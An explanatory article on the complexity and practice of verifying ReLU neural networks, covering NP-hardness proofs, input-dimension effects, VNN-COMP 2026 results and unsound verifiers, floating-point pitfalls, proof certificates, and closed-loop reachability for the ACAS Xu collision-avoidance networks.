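In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary. With one input the boundary is a point, with two inputs it is a line, and with three it is a plane. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, although three neurons have eight on-off patterns. For n neurons and d inputs, the largest possible number of pieces is

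C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

To see why, add the boundaries one at a time. The newest boundary is a flat space with d − 1 dimensions, and the earlier boundaries cut it into pieces of its own. Each of those pieces divides one existing piece of the input space in two. If P(n, d) is the largest possible count, then

P(n, d) = P(n − 1, d) + P(n − 1, d − 1),

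and the sum above follows from this rule.

For 300 neurons, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁰ pieces with five inputs and about 10²⁶ with sixteen. Both are far below the 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns that would exist if every neuron could switch independently. When the number of inputs d is much smaller than the number of neurons n, the largest term grows roughly like nᵈ, so the number of inputs is again an exponent.

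These figures only illustrate the effect of dimension, because ACAS Xu has six hidden layers of 50 neurons instead of one layer of 300. In a deeper network, each layer can cut every piece left by earlier layers. With five inputs, 50 neurons can cut a piece into at most about 2.4 million, so six layers can produce at most (2.4 million)⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces. With sixteen inputs, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10⁷⁷.

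In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025, extended September 2026), Froese, Grillo and colleagues base an algorithm on this count. It lists the pieces layer by layer and solves a linear program on each. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the algorithm takes time proportional to n^((ℓ − 1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

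In practice, verifiers do far less work than this limit allows. Reluplex averaged about 1,200 splits per network for property 3, far fewer than 10³⁸. Most pieces lie outside the input region or may not exist in a trained network, and a verifier can use one tight bound to check many pieces at once.

### Verification is NP-complete

No known method avoids exponential growth for every network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means that a program can quickly confirm that one exists when given a suitable hint, and can quickly translate any other problem that can be checked this way into a verification problem. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve thousands of problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

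Katz and colleagues argued this in 2017 by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3-SAT formula contains variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. An example with four variables and two clauses is

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₄).

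Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, translate such a formula into a network with a single hidden layer. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Applied to the example, their construction gives

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| + |x₄ − ½| − p₁ − p₂

p₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

p₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₄))

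Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(½ − x). The four absolute values add up to at most 2, and reach 2 only if every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). For such inputs, p₁ is 0 if the first clause is true and 1 if it is false, and likewise for p₂ and the second clause.

So y reaches 2 only for an input that makes the whole formula true. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) does this, while (0, 0, 0, 0) makes the first clause false and gives y = 1. Proving that y stays below 2 throughout the box would prove that the formula has no solution. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs and 2n + m ReLUs, and the value to reach is n/2.

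Sälzer and Lange argue that the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues had two flaws, although they do not doubt its conclusion. The proof used the counterexample itself as the hint, but the counterexample's coordinates are real numbers, and the proof did not ensure that a program could write them down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on or off state of every ReLU, which leaves only a linear program to solve.

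The other flaw was in the translation from 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues had included a component to reject every input that was not close to 0 or 1, but it accepted everything in between. They corrected this component in an extended version, slightly differently from Sälzer and Lange, but that version still had the problem with the hint.

The problem also remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, when the weights are restricted. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks whose weights and biases all take one of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) includes a version of the result with only two values, c and −c, provided that the property may contain arbitrary linear conditions.

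### What makes a formula hard for a verifier

Splitting an input's range at ½ amounts to deciding whether its variable is true or false. A verifier with good linear bounds can discard a part of the input region as soon as the decisions so far make some clause false. If the clause contains three different variables, this removes an eighth of all assignments. A formula is hard when the verifier must follow many long chains of decisions before it reaches such contradictions.

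If every clause has three different variables and the formula has no solution, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. It stays at least 1 below the value it would have to reach, however long the formula is, so the difficulty does not come from a shrinking margin. But y can equal n/2 − 1 at every corner of the box where exactly one clause fails. A box has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, and these near misses can be spread among them. Adaptive splitting may then have to examine an exponential number of parts.

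NP-completeness concerns the worst case. A particular formula may still be quick to solve, and a trained controller may contain nothing like a hard formula. Verification researchers also appear to use encoded formulas as tests. Ladner and colleagues mention a benchmark in the 2026 competition called sat_relu, a name that suggests networks of this kind.

### A few inputs can still be hard

In the translation from 3-SAT, a formula with more variables needs a network with more inputs, so the result doesn't show whether verification is easy for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. The enumeration algorithm partly answers this question because it runs in polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, although the degree of the polynomial rises with every input.

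A better kind of algorithm would take time

ρ(d) · Nᶜ,

where N is the size of the problem in bits, ρ is any function of the number of inputs, and c is the same for every d. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable. The dimension could still contribute a large factor, but it would no longer be an exponent on the size of the network.

A related problem is deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. An algorithm can solve this in time (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the number of neurons, where d is the number of input variables. For five input variables, the first factor is 7,776 regardless of the number of neurons.

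Froese and colleagues prove that verification almost certainly has no algorithm of this kind. They study a basic question: does a ReLU network with one output ever produce a positive value? In the extended version, they establish the following for every fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2:

- The problem is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems of increasing difficulty, and computer scientists believe that their hardest problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.
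- No algorithm solves the problem in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) for any function ρ, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The notation o(d) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in time 2^o(n).
- Both results hold even if every bias in the network is zero.

The output layer counts towards ℓ, so ℓ = 2 means a network with a single hidden layer. This question is a special case of verification, so the lower bound applies to verification in general. Listing all the pieces is therefore optimal in the worst case for a fixed number of layers, up to constant factors in the exponent.

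For a single hidden layer, the proof uses a problem about graphs. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues translate this into a network with one input per colour as follows:

1. Give every vertex its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum.
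2. For each colour, build a function of that colour's input that is zero except for a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each vertex with that colour. Setting the input to the top of a spike selects the vertex.
3. For each pair of colours, build a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each edge between those colours. It reaches 1 when the selected vertices are joined.
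4. Add up all these functions.

With five colours, step 2 gives five functions and step 3 gives ten, so the output can reach 15 only if the graph contains the required group. Otherwise, it never exceeds 14. Each spike takes three ReLUs, as in the one-input network with the spike near x = 0.35, so a graph with 1,000 vertices and 20,000 edges becomes a network with 63,000 hidden neurons and only five inputs. The verifier still has to search through many narrow spikes for each input, and the spikes that matter depend on the other inputs.

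Froese and colleagues show that even approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d. Under the usual complexity conjectures, any method that always computes bounds quickly must therefore give very loose bounds for some networks.

Verification is NP-hard even for a network with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. The digits of that input can encode a long list of choices. Successive hidden layers can extract the digits one at a time, and the remaining layers can then check the choices against a formula. Fixing the number of inputs therefore guarantees polynomial time only if the number of layers is also fixed.

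The lower bounds describe how the worst-case verification time grows as the number of inputs, d, increases. They don't give a minimum time for five inputs, and a trained controller with five inputs may be much easier to verify than a network built from a graph.

### Why some image networks are easier to verify

Verifiers have proved properties of image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs, all of which can vary, which seems to contradict the argument that each additional input multiplies the work. They can do this because each pixel can usually change only slightly, so most neurons may be stable.

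For a neuron in the first hidden layer, let z₀ be its weighted sum at the centre of the region, and let each input change by at most ε. The sum then lies between

z₀ − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) and z₀ + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

where w₁ to w_d are the neuron's weights. The neuron is unstable only if this interval contains both negative and positive values.

In an invented example, an image network has 784 inputs and weights that average 0.05 in absolute value, so they add up to about 39. If ε is 0.01, each neuron's sum can move by about 0.39 in either direction. If the values of z₀ are spread evenly between −5 and 5, about 8% of the neurons are unstable. A controller with 16 inputs has far fewer, but if its weights average 0.5 and its input ranges extend 0.5 to either side of the centre, its sums can move by 4. With the same spread of z₀, about 80% of its neurons are unstable. The share in the image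 network would be nearly as high if ε rose to 0.1. The same formula holds for any network.

Only unstable neurons create pieces within the region. Replacing n by the number of unstable neurons in the earlier formula gives these limits for one hidden layer:

| Inputs that vary | Unstable neurons | Most pieces possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 21,700 |
| 784 | 20 | About 1 million |
| 5 | 300 | About 2 × 10¹⁰ |
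| 16 | 300 | About 10²⁶ |
| 784 | 300 | About 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

With 20 unstable neurons, there are at most 2²⁰ pieces however many inputs there are, but with 300, the number of pieces depends heavily on the number of inputs. Sälzer and Lange prove the related result that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, even if the number of inputs is not.

Neuron splits also suit images. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* points out that a neuron's sum usually depends on many inputs, so each split divides the region along all of them at once.

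The regions in image benchmarks are tiny compared with the set of possible images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by 0.02 in either direction, the box around a 784-pixel image contains at most about one part in 10¹⁰⁹⁶ of all possible images (0.04⁷⁸⁴). The region for ACAS Xu property 1 contains about one part in 5,000 of its networks' input space. A proof for an image network therefore covers a much smaller fraction of the input space, even though the network has many more inputs.

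Safety properties for controllers often cover wide input regions because they describe whole kinds of situation, such as any in which an intruder is distant and slow. Pore and colleagues had to divide the regions for their surgical controller even though it had only eight inputs.

### Experiments with different numbers of inputs

Measuring the effect of dimension alone is difficult, because changing the number of inputs also changes the network. *Fast BATLLNN* (2021) comes close in its tests of a verifier for two-level lattice networks, a special design that takes the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. The experiment varied the number of inputs from 1 to 30, generated 20 networks for each number, and kept the two other measures of network size at 64.

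The median time rose with the number of inputs, but the shortest and longest times grew very slowly, and no run timed out on a machine with 32 processor cores. The grid argument predicts much faster growth. The paper suggests that the slow growth may come from its method of generating networks, which seems to produce problems that need about the same number of steps on average once they reach a certain size. The verifier also exploits the networks' special design, so the result may not hold for ordinary ReLU networks.

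*DISCO Verification* (2021) reports steeper growth over a smaller range. For three of its test networks, which all have the label "super", verification without splitting took these times:

| Inputs | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 seconds |
| 3 | 0.77 seconds |
| 4 | 5.43 seconds |

The time rose 32-fold with two more inputs. But a five-input network labeled "simple" took only 0.018 seconds, so other properties of the network can affect the time more than the number of inputs does. Three measurements are also too few to distinguish exponential growth from steep polynomial growth.

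The grid estimate for sixteen inputs was 317 years, yet Corsi and colleagues checked 300 of the colonoscopy controllers they had trained, each with sixteen inputs, over wide regions. Their experiment did not vary the number of inputs, so it cannot show how fast the cost grows. A more direct test would use one trained controller and one property, hold all but a few inputs constant, and then free the constant inputs one by one, recording the unstable neurons and the margin at each step.

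## What can current tools check, and can their answers be trusted?

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July. The competition covers more tools and problems under the same rules than any other source, but some of its percentages are easy to misread.

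### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark, such as ACAS Xu, is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total at most six hours.

Tools earn points for correct answers, with no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

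Because a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, a tool that is right with probability p gains on average from answering only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 15/16, or about 94%. This deters guessing only if the organisers can detect a wrong answer. They usually don't know in advance which properties are true, so a false claim of proof goes unpunished unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

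### ACAS Xu after nine years

Katz and colleagues checked their ten properties on 171 combinations of property and network. The competition has 186 combinations because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. It allows 116 seconds for each combination. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. CORA settled all but two, and NeuralSAT all but three.

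Reluplex took nearly three hours per network for property 1 and timed out on four networks. The first 45 entries in the published list of run times appear to be for this property on the 45 networks, and PyRAT proved each one in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, not counting startup time. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but nnenum, which uses only ordinary processors, still took only 1 to 78 seconds. Better algorithms therefore probably account for much of the gain.

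Splitting is still essential. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

Not all 47 violations are dangerous faults. Reluplex had already found 36 of them, and 35 of those concerned property 2 and were later judged acceptable. If the first 45 entries are for property 1, which holds on every network, at least ten of the other eleven violations come from the fifteen combinations that Katz and colleagues had left out. They had not required the property to hold for those networks.

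The original ten ACAS Xu properties no longer separate the best tools, but other questions about the same networks still do. Two new benchmarks use these networks with queries that only version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express directly. Judging by its name, one compares two networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of its instances, and PyRAT, in second place, settled 40. The other benchmark appears to test monotonicity, and all 50 of its properties are false.

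### Results across benchmarks

The table shows the largest share of instances that any single tool settled. The effective input dimension is the number of inputs that vary within the region.

| Benchmark | Effective input dimension | Input region | Instances | Best share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | Whole bounded state space | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Boxes that describe kinds of encounter | 186 | 100% |
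| cGAN | 5 | Small ranges for a distance and four noise values | 21 | 95.2% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | Ring between two levels of a stability function | 80 | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not listed | Not listed | 50 | 100% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | Box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Small box around one image | 200 | 80.0% |
| Challenging certified training | 3,072 or more | Small box around one image | 60 | 63.3% |
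| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | Small box around one image | 200 | 89.0% |
| VGGNet16 | Up to 150,528 | From one changed pixel to all of them | 18 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace | About 1.2 million | Not listed | 6 | 100% |

The controllers and control certificates at the top of the table have few inputs and perfect scores. But the two benchmarks with the most inputs also have perfect scores, and cGAN, with only five inputs, has an instance that neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck settled. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how the computation needed grows with the number of inputs.

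One reason is that the proposers choose the instances. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built the challenging certified training benchmark from six image classifiers. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it timed out on 5% of the 60,000. He then selected ten properties for each classifier, including three that had timed out and three that had taken at least 100 seconds. In the competition, with about six minutes per instance, the same tool solved 63.3%, down from 95%, mostly because of the selection.

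The α,β-CROWN team selected the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances in a similar way, removing images that plain CROWN could verify. The team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks. Its members may know those networks better than their rivals, though removing the easy instances also makes the task harder for their own tool.

The regions also differ greatly in width. In cersyve, they cover every state within the system's limits. MetaRoom, a benchmark on recognising objects in rooms, has 5,376 inputs, and its two best-known kinds of perturbation are camera movements along one axis and rotations about another. The movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees. Three tools solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 instances, but the images within regions this small are nearly identical.

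Some scores also come mainly from counterexamples, which are usually easier to find than proofs. All six Collins Aerospace properties are false, and four tools found a counterexample to each, even though the network takes 1.2 million inputs. On traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or activations take only two values, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, but no tool proved any property.

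SuperSimple's results give a rough measure of the difference. In the main track, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. These figures fall to 66% and 24% without the SafeNLP benchmark, which supplied more than half of the counterexamples.

Finally, the networks differ in size and structure. The cGAN networks take only five inputs but generate and then evaluate a whole image, using up to 68 million parameters. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows more directly that difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. It uses networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which makes verification harder even though the inputs and the property stay the same.

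### Comparison with 2025

The scoring rules were the same in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, seven ranked tools competed on 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, there were 24 main and 6 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT third in both years, while NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth.

The reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years. If the listing is accurate, NeuralSAT itself did not change, and it fell because of new competitors, improved rivals and a different set of problems. It still settled 98.4% of the ACAS Xu instances.

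A total score can't measure progress between the two years, because the organisers scale scores on each benchmark to the best tool present and many benchmarks are new. Ladner and colleagues propose adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### The upper edge: transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are difficult to verify partly because of attention. An attention layer weights each part of the input by factors it computes from the input, so it multiplies quantities that both vary. A ReLU neuron becomes linear once a verifier fixes it as on or off, but a product of two varying quantities stays nonlinear after any number of splits, so the verifier can tighten its bounds but can't make them exact.

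The competition's ViT benchmark therefore uses very small vision transformers (transformers that process images), with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each colour value can change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

Current tools can answer only very limited questions about larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks the full path from word vectors to output label in BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 4.4 million parameters. It also applies the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The aim there is to certify that the model's most likely next token, or piece of text, stays the same under small changes to its internal inputs.

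GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method uses a shortlist of 20 to compare the top token directly with the next highest-scoring tokens. For the rest, it estimates from samples a limit on how fast their scores can change, then doubles that limit for safety. But samples can miss the place where scores change fastest, just as the tests of the small network missed its spike. The GPT-2 result is therefore evidence of stability but doesn't strictly prove it.

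A small change to a word's vector may also produce a vector that matches no word. A region around one sentence can therefore contain infinitely many network inputs but no other sentence that a person could write.

NeuralSAT's developers are working on the same problem. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, they aim to develop an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of simple sets, such as zonotopes, with rules for passing them through each layer.

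Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification* that standard bound-propagation programs keep the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single processor. A program that stores every coefficient needs 10 billion numbers to express bounds on 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 others. At four bytes each, these numbers take 40 GB, more than the 24 GB on the graphics processor of the competition's most popular machine. The paper adapts methods for training large models to divide this data among several processors.

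The SafeNLP benchmark uses networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons. The benchmark's developers make each input region by generating rewordings and misspellings of a sentence and taking the smallest box that contains all their vectors. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, of which 662 had counterexamples. A proof covers the classifier but doesn't show that the language model would map a new rewording to a vector inside the box.

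### Wrong answers in 2026

A verifier is an ordinary program, and a bug can make it declare a false property proved. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in their slides for *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers run to more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have reported several such bugs. The competition penalised these answers:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where |
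|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54), malware classifiers (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had none.

The counts combine two faults with very different consequences. If a tool reports a false property as proven, an engineer may put a dangerous controller into service. If it reports a violation without a valid counterexample, the engineer can discover the mistake by running the network. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output, which probably explains most of the 955 counted against Agate.

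The totals sometimes show what kind of error a tool made. ACT correctly found 46 of the 47 counterexamples for ACAS Xu, so at least two of its three errors there were false alarms on true properties. NeuralSAT's errors on SafeNLP are more worrying. It proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of its errors were on true properties and at least 58 were on false ones. For each of those 58, it either claimed to have proved a false property or gave an unusable counterexample. The errors reduced its SafeNLP score to zero. If it had answered "unknown" instead, NeuralSAT would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT in the main ranking.

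A tool can also reach a correct verdict without a valid proof. SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the extremes and answers "proved" if the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. SobolBox still received credit for proving 115 properties on ACAS Xu because those properties happen to be true.

Agreement between tools that use different methods is better evidence. Five tools proved the same 139 ACAS Xu properties. Among them, nnenum uses star sets, PyRAT uses zonotopes, and α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds. A bug in one tool is unlikely to have made all five wrong on the same instance, though they could share an assumption, such as exact arithmetic.

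### Two hundred proofs that nobody can confirm

On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks.

Such a result is hard to judge because of how the α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark. The team removed the instances that a simple CROWN-like method could verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. The remaining properties may well be true, but a program that printed "proved" for every instance would have scored the same 2,000 points. The team warns that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

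ACT's other results give little reason to expect such a lead. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT might have a method that suits these transformers, but its description in the competition report does not mention one. Up to 77 of its claimed proofs are for properties that α,β-CROWN did not prove, and nobody knows whether those properties are true.

### Hidden counterexamples

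A tester can expose false proofs by building a network with a known counterexample and keeping the counterexample's location secret. Any verifier that claims to have proved the property is then wrong, even if no competing tool finds the counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) introduced this test, and the α,β-CROWN team based the competition's SoundnessBench on it.

The counterexample in the one-input network with the spike can stay hidden because the output is flat almost everywhere. An attack that starts at x = 0.1 and relies on the slope can't tell which way to move, but the person who built the network knows to look at x = 0.35. SoundnessBench hides known counterexamples in the same way in networks with up to about 12,000 inputs.

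Several tools each proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found only 7 and CORA none. PyRAT and CORA were still sound on this test, because they left the other instances undecided. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN received one, which took 150 points off its score of 590 and put it behind Vibecheck.

SAT ReLU, whose answers are also known in advance, caught errors by SuperSimple and CORA. But passing such tests doesn't prove that a tool is sound. SoundnessBench uses only common operations such as weighted sums, convolutions and ReLUs, so it can't expose a bug in the code for attention. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, which could not have tested ACT's claims about vision transformers anyway.

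### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a bug-free verifier may prove a property of a slightly different function from the one that runs on the aircraft or robot. Roy and colleagues warn that the proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the controller rounds after every step.

An extreme example is the one-neuron network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic, y = x, so the property y ≥ 0.5 is true. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers hold 24 significant binary digits, and 16,777,216 is 2²⁴. The next number that fits is 16,777,218. Adding any x up to 1 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and y is 0. The exact property holds for every input in the region, and the program violates it for every one of them.

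Trained networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about

n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For a neuron with 50 inputs, this bound on the rounding error is about three millionths of that sum. Later layers can enlarge the error, so the bound for one neuron doesn't limit the error in the network's output. But for most inputs, rounding probably can't change the chosen action. It matters when two scores are almost equal, and verifiers concentrate their search on those inputs.

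The order of the additions also affects the result. If the network above subtracted 16,777,216 before adding x, it would give the right answer. Graphics processors and ordinary processors can add the same products in different orders, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on each.

A verifier must account for arithmetic errors both in its own calculations and in the deployed network's. It can guard against its own errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the network's errors, it must also widen each neuron's range by the largest error that computing that neuron can introduce.

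Such safeguards can be hard to keep on fast hardware. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They ran their 2025 competition entry on a machine without a graphics processor, but for 2026 they chose a machine with one. Their stated guarantee does not cover computations on the graphics processor.

### Near misses and the rule on tolerances

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. The output of the network with the spike peaks at exactly 1, so the property that y never exceeds 1 is true. With a tolerance, x = 0.35 could still count as a counterexample. One tool could therefore prove the property while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules.

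For 2026, the organisers made two changes. The input must now lie exactly within the region. They then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and classify the result as follows:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claim of proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets 10 points, but the result does not overrule a proof.

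The adaptive cruise control results probably include such a case. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so each must have reported one for at least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. None of the three tools lost points. The new rule would explain this if the extra counterexample was valid only within the tolerance.

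For a controller, this disagreement is a sign that the safety margin is nearly zero. An engineer could instead require a minimum margin, such as a difference of at least 0.001 between the two best scores, so that small rounding errors couldn't reverse the result. This stricter property might fail in places where the original holds.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Duong and colleagues want verifiers to make proofs checkable too, by producing a certificate that a separate program can check. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much smaller and easier to inspect than the verifier.

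With branch and bound, such a certificate is naturally a list of cases with a short argument for each. For the two-input network and the property y ≤ 2.5, three cases are enough.

| Case | What is known about y | Input limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
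| Both on | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that no multiplier is negative, and that the inequalities add up to the stated result. It must also check the upper line for h₂ in the first case, which is valid because x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2. In a deeper network, the certificate has to justify such a range for every neuron whose relaxation it uses.

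The verifier can find the multipliers with fast, inexact arithmetic, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid inequality. If rounding makes them slightly worse, the check may fail to prove the property, but it can't prove a false one. The checker can use exact fractions for its own sums.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for property 1 of ACAS Xu. If each resulting case needed a thousand multipliers, the certificate would hold 37 million numbers, or about 300 MB at eight bytes each. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases, but the verifier must still save details that it could otherwise discard, and exact fractions take longer to add than floating-point numbers. Very hard properties need the most splits, so they would have the largest certificates.

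Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. These would be useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Stanley Bak and a colleague built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding system, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 instances in the main track without a penalty, a better record on errors than most tools written by people. But the competition could expose a false proof only where some tool found a counterexample. Certificates would let engineers check each of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs without trusting its code, which may contain mistakes its developers never noticed.

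Checking a certificate would not show that the property holds under the deployed network's floating-point arithmetic unless the checker also modelled the rounding. It also would not detect an error in how the verifier read the network file unless the checker read the original file independently.

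## What does a proof about the network say about the whole system?

The proofs described so far establish open-loop properties, which relate one input of the network to one output. Safety depends on closed-loop properties, which describe how the network and the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, behave together over time. For ACAS Xu, the plant is the pair of aircraft, and one closed-loop property is that they never collide.

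### Acceptable decisions that end in a collision

Suppose a verifier proves that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead and flying towards the ownship. The network could satisfy this property by repeatedly advising a strong left turn for one second, a strong right turn for two seconds and a strong left turn for one more. The ownship's heading would swing 3 degrees to either side, and at 1,000 feet per second the aircraft would never move more than about 52 feet from its original line. An intruder approaching along that line at the same altitude would therefore pass within 500 feet horizontally, which researchers count as a near mid-air collision.

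A property that forbade reversing a turn would exclude this network, but also reversals that a manoeuvring intruder makes necessary. Properties of single decisions can rule out particular mistakes, but a verifier has to model how the aircraft move to rule out the collision.

### Following the states forward

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can be in at a given time. Clavière and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide safety for every system with a nonlinear plant. They therefore compute an over-approximation of the reachable set. For ACAS Xu, their method works as follows:

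1. Start with a box of possible states (positions, headings and speeds) and the advisory now in force.
2. Compute a box that contains every state the aircraft could pass through during the next second under that advisory, and a tighter box for the end of that second.
3. Convert the starting box into the network's inputs, bound the five scores, and list every advisory that could have the lowest score.
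4. Pair the end-of-second box with each advisory on the list. Each pair is a starting point for the next second.
5. Repeat until the intruder has left sensor range in every box, or until the time limit.

If no box overlaps the collision region and every box leaves sensor range in time, the system is safe from every starting state. An overlap is inconclusive because the boxes can include states the system never reaches. Step 3 uses the state at the start of each one-second interval because the model allows up to a second for the network to compute its advisory, which then takes effect in the next interval.

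Errors accumulate because each step starts from the enlarged box that the previous step produced. Suppose the intruder's possible positions, as seen from the ownship, fill a square. When the ownship turns by 3 degrees, the square turns relative to the ownship's nose, and the smallest upright box that contains the turned square is 5% wider than the original. After 20 such steps the box would be 2.7 times as wide, even if the true set of positions never grew.

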